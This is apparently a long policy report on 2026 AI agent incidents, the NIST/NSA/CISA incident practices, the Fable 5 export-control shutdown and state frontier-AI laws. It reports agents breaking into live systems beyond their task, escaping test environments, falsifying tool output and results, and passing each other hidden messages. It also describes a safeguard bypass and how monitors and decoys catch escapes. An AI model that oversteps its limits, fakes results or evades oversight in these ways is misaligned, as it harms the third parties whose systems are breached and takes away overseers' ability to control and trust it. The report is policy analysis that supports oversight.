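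After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found a different kind of failure. In three cases, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations, according to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026). The models were supposed to break into practice targets. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that, because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines were connected to the live internet while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

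These agents had no barrier to break through, and they had less reason to hold back because they had been told that nothing was real. Checking the network connection before the tests would have taken little effort and might have prevented all three cases. Anthropic's review found only about one breach per 47,000 runs. Most tests would miss something that rare, but it is still too frequent for a popular product. At a hundredth of that rate, a service handling 10 million agent tasks a day would still have about two breaches a day. This example only illustrates scale, because ordinary office work should be safer than hacking exercises.

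The co-founder of the security firm Mitiga writes in TechRadar that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or evaluation between July and October. He counts over 80 himself, and about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. These totals don't give a rate, because the companies haven't published how many comparable runs went well. The two sources also count different kinds of event.

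Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

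OpenAI says strengthening its safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". A company that pauses evaluations also stops learning what its models can do, so a pause is most useful when the company changes something before it restarts. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools and involves models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the Astra class, it requires this monitoring in every use with tools. But OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves how long to pause and what would be enough to resume.

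### Ten federal practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the term the Trump administration now uses for AI in general. NIST contributed through CAISSI, its centre for testing AI models.

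The document defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures that define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control incident originates with the AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system.

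An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. The definition leaves out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. This separates attacks on agents from the agents' own failures, but a company may not know at first which it is facing. The July break-in seems to fit the definition, since nobody at OpenAI or outside it told the agents to attack. Anthropic's three cases are harder to classify, because the models were following instructions to break into something and the operator's mistake had given them real targets.

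The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | What they ask for, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Least privilege, strict network allowlists, ways to stop agents quickly, drills, outside auditors, and a risk assessment that satisfies senior leaders before work starts |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | A defined scope for each agent, monitoring of its reasoning and network traffic, decoys that reveal an escape, and logs the agent can't reach |
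| Respond | 5. Preserving and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity | Keeping model weights and time-stamped logs, having people verify key facts, stopping affected agents automatically, pausing similar ones and cancelling credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before agents resume | Rebuilding from clean copies, checking that every control works, and replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
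| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Telling everyone whose systems the agent compromised, meeting legal duties, and volunteering details of control incidents and near-misses |

The seventh practice addresses a mistake OpenAI made in July, when it repaired the package service and restarted its tests without understanding how the agents had been using the service. The practices also call for care in retraining a model after an incident. Penalising a model for a visible escape could teach it to hide the next one, so recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect.

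These measures are sensible but voluntary. The practices call for work to start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Those leaders are also responsible for the company's schedule and revenue. The practices recommend independent auditors, but a company can choose not to hire any.

Mitiga's co-founder objects that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, while the victims so far have been others. For example, an OpenAI agent breached Services Australia's Medicare portal, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days later. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Many companies keep their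 logs for only 90 days, so a victim may lose the evidence before it learns of the breach. The practices ask developers to notify affected parties, but they are voluntary and can't force a company to do so quickly.

He also points out that the practices call for monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host computer and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts in a customer's systems. The omission matters to any firm that uses agents, because its own records of those accounts are evidence not written by the agent.

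The agencies have offered such firms some guidance. NSA's publications list includes joint guidance from April called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, and NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. There is also a case for not making the details compulsory yet, because a law that required today's methods could soon be requiring the wrong ones. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices and even common terminology as nascent.

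The practices may gain some force even if no law requires them. Lawyers from Epstein Becker Green, writing in The National Law Review, expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company designed or used its AI reasonably. They also expect the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Their prediction gives a cautious company a reason to follow the practices now and to record where it departs from them.

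### Who answers for the agent

During training and testing, the developer chooses the model, the task and the containment, so it seems right that the developer should answer for the result. An outside evaluator complicates this slightly, because each party may think the other has disconnected the test machines from the internet. Their contract should specify whose job that is. If the agent breaks into another organisation, that organisation shouldn't have to wait for the two to settle who was responsible, since it didn't sign their contract.

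Once a customer uses the agent, the fairest rule is that the customer and the developer are each responsible for what they control. The customer decides what the agent may access, which actions need approval and whether anyone reads the alerts. The developer trains the model, supplies its safeguards and knows from testing how it tends to misbehave. Suppose a database agent deletes a customer's old records. If the customer gave it permission to delete them when the job didn't require it, the customer should bear most of the blame for the loss. Much more of the responsibility belongs to the developer if the agent bypassed a restriction that the customer had set up correctly, especially if the developer had seen the model do this in testing.

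Vendors' contracts won't necessarily follow that rule. According to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency's top IT official*, James Wolff, the chief information officer of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, complained that technology companies push too much security risk onto their customers and that some customers learn of a breach from the news. He was talking about technology suppliers in general, but customers have more to lose when an agent acts on their live systems. Participants in NIST's workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers advise companies to review their terms on notice, cooperation and indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses).

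The developer often holds the record of what the agent reasoned and tried to do, while the customer's systems record what changed, so neither side can easily prove its case alone. A customer should therefore secure a right to the agent's records before an incident and keep its own logs for longer than 90 days. Large firms can bargain for such terms, but a small hospital probably has to accept the developer's standard contract, so its best protection is to give the agent very little access.

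## US government review and emergency orders

Developers made most of the decisions described so far, including which models to restrict and which users to approve. The US government began to take part in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models that were already in use, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

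### Voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), creates a review of AI models' cyber abilities only. Agencies had 60 days to design classified tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA sets this threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The order doesn't separately name an official to apply the threshold to each model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu assumes the NSA Director does this too.

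A participating developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

The window therefore comes before a limited release, and the public release may be much later. Press accounts sometimes miss this distinction, as when CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing models before the public gets them. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 May, the government's access would begin on 30 January at the earliest, three months before the public release. But the order sets no minimum gap between the two releases, so the developer could release the model to the public a day after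 the partners get it.

A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is plenty for running existing tests, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against UK AISI's hardened network took less than a day. But AISI took five months to prepare that network, so thirty days is too short to build a new test when a model shows an unexpected ability.

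The order gives no criteria for trusted partners beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Small organisations like these had little chance of joining Project Glasswing at its launch. They still can't use the order to compel access, because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

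The order also states that nothing in its review provisions authorises mandatory licensing. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a developer that opts out of review could find it harder to win government contracts, get federal cybersecurity help or become a trusted partner.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published the framework. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed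 what was still unknown: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. No public version appears to have been released by early December.

The question about foreign governments matters because UK AISI has produced much of the public evidence on these models. If developers who joined the American review had to withhold their models from AISI, outsiders would know less about those models.

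A coalition from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company that attended can plan its release dates around the rules, while a small one has to decide whether to volunteer for review without seeing them.

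The White House could publish the review procedure, including who is eligible, how long each step takes, how it protects trade secrets and how it picks partners, without revealing any test questions. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and hostile governments would learn from the pass mark which abilities worry the NSA. Neither concern applies to the procedure.

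Liu mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. The centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This reform is easier and would help more people.

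Outsiders can hardly judge how the review has worked, because they see neither the tests nor the results. The closest public example came on 26 June, before the framework existed. OpenAI had shown the government its new model, GPT-5.6, and at the government's request released it first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The case shows that the government could get a staged release by asking, although OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. It doesn't show that the delay prevented any harm.

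### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go dark

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says the company was told in a call at 1 p.m. on Friday to take down both models within 90 minutes, and that the threat wasn't explained.

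Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign national, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The rule applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Fable's users lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's call.

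Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to look beyond employees' logins and trace every internal tool that might pass a foreign colleague's request to one of the models, including software set to adopt the newest model automatically.

On 26 June a second letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The exemption covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of those partners but did not apply to Fable 5, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

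Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

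### Did the danger justify the order?

The government's case rests on a partner's warning about Fable and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had shown that people could get round Fable's guardrails. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his account that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, that the government asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or pull the model, and that the export order came only after Anthropic refused. An official told Axios that Mythos was above the level of every other model, and that the government needed time to harden its own systems before models of that class spread.

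Amazon's role makes the alarm more credible because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose. Officials also had to act before they could know how much the bypass exposed. If it had unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities, each day of delay would have given criminals and foreign intelligence services more time to use them.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was much more limited, and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also by Anthropic, adds that Fable found a number of flaws this way and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tried, including its small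 Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it got some outside support. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong".

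If a small, widely available model can write the same code, withdrawing Fable does not stop an attacker from getting it. That is a good reason not to treat the report as proof of a new weapon, but it is weaker evidence that the bypass could not produce anything worse, and a short pause to find out would have been reasonable. The order's scope is harder to defend. It applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could use the bypass just as well. It also covered Mythos 5, although Glasswing partners already had that model without the cyber filters, so bypassing Fable's filters gave them nothing new.

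The order also took tools from defenders because it applied to close allies, many of whom were using Mythos to find flaws in their systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the move "baffling" when the same government was loosening limits on selling advanced chips to China. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models.

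In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also began drafting a common scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two and probably high on the last two, because anyone can ask a model to fix some code. The companies still have to decide how to combine the scores. If they add them up, an easy bypass that reveals nothing new could score as high as a difficult one that reveals a great deal.

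### Is remote access an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. BIS had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

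The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

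Sending someone a copy of a model's weights would fit these rules fairly well. But a Fable user in Toronto receives only the model's answers. To require a licence for that use, Commerce had to treat the running model as a controlled technology and access to it as an export.

Neither step had a precedent. The only earlier attempt to control AI models as exports was a Biden-era rule on model weights, which the Trump administration abandoned in 2025. Mayer Brown cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have long relied on those opinions. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

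To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, Commerce needed a further rule, which treats "releasing" controlled technology or source code to them as an export to their home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that Commerce could respond that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations don't treat giving that program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

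Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. On that theory, each dangerous answer would be an export. But Commerce's letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any controlled items that their answers would help make. And because the theory would cover only dangerous answers, Commerce would have to show that Fable's filters were too weak to stop them.

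Another problem was that the letter's licence requirement applied to every foreign national, including a Canadian programmer writing legal software, whereas the regulation it cited concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face, while Mayer Brown's lawyers call a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The legal objections seem stronger for ordinary remote users than for Anthropic employees who handled the model weights.

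Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, had developers in Canada who lost access under the order. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington to have the order set aside (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225), arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic wasn't a party to the suit, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

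Legion dropped its claims after the government lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No court had decided whether remote access to a model is an export, so Commerce could make the same claim again. Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, had sued because he feared a repeat. He asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

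Courts might not side with a future challenger. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain on national security grounds, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. That dispute began when Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and it involved different powers from the June order. It also gave people a reason to suspect that officials issued the June order out of spite. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. This doesn't prove the suspicion, but a published standard would have made it easier to test.

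### Comparing the two instruments

| | Voluntary review | Export-control letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Up to 30 days with each model, after 60 days to design the process | About a day from Amazon's call to the shutdown |
| **Precision** | One model at a time, cyber ability only | Two named models, but every foreign national and, in practice, every user |
| **Transparency** | Public order, classified tests, unpublished framework | Confidential letter, which Bloomberg published four days later; no details of the bypass |
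| **Appeal** | No enforceable rights, but a developer can decline to take part | Licence application, negotiation or lawsuit; no court ruled |

The letter's only advantage over a pre-release review was speed, which matters a great deal in an emergency, because a review that ends before release can't deal with a bypass discovered two days later. But in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the government had. Officials could have protected the public with much less disruption by having Anthropic send all security-related coding to a weaker model while they investigated, so that accountants, for example, could have kept using Fable. Export law is poorly suited to this because it controls who receives an item and offers no obvious way to order a repair.

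Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging a model's risk and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if every narrow bypass led to a recall, no developer could release a new model.

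A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review now knows that Commerce has shut down a competitor's product in a day. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that this amounts to "a de-facto licensing regime", and Conner describes the framework the same way. Because the order bans mandatory licensing, a developer can still decline review without breaking the law, but one with a very capable model would be taking a large commercial risk by doing so.

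### Who would do the reviewing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the civilian body best placed to check developers' claims. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year, a hypothetical but plausible figure, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

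The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been filling in. The centre then stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It has since been renamed CAISSI.

In November the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but extra money would do little for public trust if the centre kept its findings secret. For example, Anthropic's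 announcement about Fable's safeguards summarises what CAISI's researchers thought, but the public can't check that summary against a report from the researchers themselves.

The June order gives the leading role to the NSA, which has far more resources. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging cyberattacks, which it understands better than any civilian agency, but its expertise in the other dangers is less obvious. The order assigns nobody to review a model's biological capabilities or an agent's tendency to exceed its instructions. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

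### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six technology leaders signed on 29 September partly addresses that gap. The six were Elon Musk and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to ynet's Hebrew-language report *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*, each company promised four layers of control and audit, including strong internal controls over what its models can do and whether they keep to their intended goals.

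CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

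The accord covers how a company controls its own models, which is where the break-in at Hugging Face began. The June instruments leave out such dangers. The executive order concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks shortly before its release, and the Commerce letter concerned who could use two finished products. A board committee could also ask questions that a research team under pressure to finish a test might not.

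The accord's weakness is that each company chooses the auditor, pays for the audit and writes the minimum standards. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit, but they apply accounting rules that others wrote and can face penalties for approving false accounts. The accord is voluntary, and the administration had not said by November how it would monitor compliance. A company could meet every deadline with lax standards and an auditor who sees very little. The most useful thing to look for in January is whether the companies publish their standards and what their auditors may examine.

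Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate in November 2026, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Committees can subpoena documents, including the unpublished review framework, though the administration could resist handing over anything classified.

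## Laws, audits and penalties

The White House accord and the NSA's review are voluntary. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois impose binding duties on developers of the strongest models. Unlike chatbot rules, these duties don't depend on a consumer talking to the model, so they can apply to a model that only a few organisations use.

### Which developers the laws cover

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 55 requires developers to test such a model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce its systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect it from theft. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice explains how to meet these requirements. Signing the code is voluntary, but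 a company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, which refused in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies.

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Most of their duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

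The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, even if the model is below the threshold. This power could cover a small model specialised in finding software flaws. The states have no equivalent power.

| Instrument | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Goes to the Commission, with a public summary where needed | Public | Public from 2027 | Public from 2028 |
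| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Outside testers under the code, with exceptions | Voluntary | None | Annual from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Under a separate directive | Yes | None in this law | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
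| Power to restrict a model | Yes | No | No | No |

### Safety frameworks and risk assessments

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework covering its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer must also comply with that framework, so if it includes a promise like OpenAI's to halt development of a Critical model, California can seek a fine when the developer breaks that promise.

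Under California's law, the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore penalizes developers more readily for breaking their commitments than for making weak ones. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) is slightly stricter. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them.

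A developer must also publish a report on a model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it releases the model. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details. European disclosures go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This allows regulators to see details too sensitive to publish, but it leaves outsiders with less to check.

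All three states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon counts even if a person does the rest. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". A billion-dollar attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step therefore falls outside the definition, although developers' own cyber thresholds cover this kind of help.

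### Incident reports

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. In all three states, a developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as death or injury caused by loss of control or by theft of or tampering with model weights. If a foreign government stole a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report it on this ground until the theft caused death or injury. By contrast, signatories to the European code must report a theft of weights within five days.

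The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such deception. This is the only part that might fit the July break-in at Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt. The agents' falsified tool output might count, because the test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. It is debatable whether the falsified output showed a "materially increased" risk. If the incident was reportable, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after it traced the attack to its agents.

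An earlier version of New York's law would have suited production tools better. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, that version gave as an example of a safety incident a model acting without a user's request, if this suggested that the model could cause critical harm. The legislature replaced that wording with California's definition.

The reports are confidential. The states will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. None of the three laws requires a developer whose model breaks into an organisation's systems to tell that organisation.

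### Independent audits

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state also receives only the redacted copy.

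The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. It doesn't establish that the model is safe, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The European code comes closer to testing safety because it requires independent evaluation of the model itself. A signatory can skip that evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

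California chose a voluntary audit system. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If a model causes harm and the victim sues, a court may consider an audit that met the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives cautious companies some reason to volunteer. Newsom also signed AB 1405 that day, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

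### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois prohibit developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that in California these employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

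Both laws give this protection only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package store and notices agents leaving each other messages there might not qualify. General whistleblower law may still help that engineer. Illinois amended its Whistleblower Act to cover good-faith reports of violations of the new law, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

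### Fines and the power to restrict

A developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover faces a European fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns in about 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, but a state fine is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a model early. The state penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must report critical incidents, but the state laws set no fine for failing to do so.

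The Commission can demand documents and have independent experts test a model. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, but it doesn't approve models in advance. In the three states, the attorney general can sue for penalties, but the laws don't give anyone the power to hold back a model.

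### One model and fifty partners

Suppose a San Francisco company with $5 billion in revenue trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. The model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber ability. Staff in California start using it on 1 October 2026. On 1 February 2027, the company gives access to 50 partners, including a bank in New York, an insurer in Chicago and a power company in Germany.

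| Date | What happens | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | Internal use begins | Follow the published framework, including its rules for internal use |
| By about 1 January 2027 | Three months of internal use | Send California a confidential summary of any internal risk assessment |
| 1 February 2027 | Partners get access | Publish a transparency report; file ownership and contact details in New York and Illinois; send the Commission a report on the model under the European code |
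| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's remaining duties begin | Publish a framework under Illinois law and hire an auditor |

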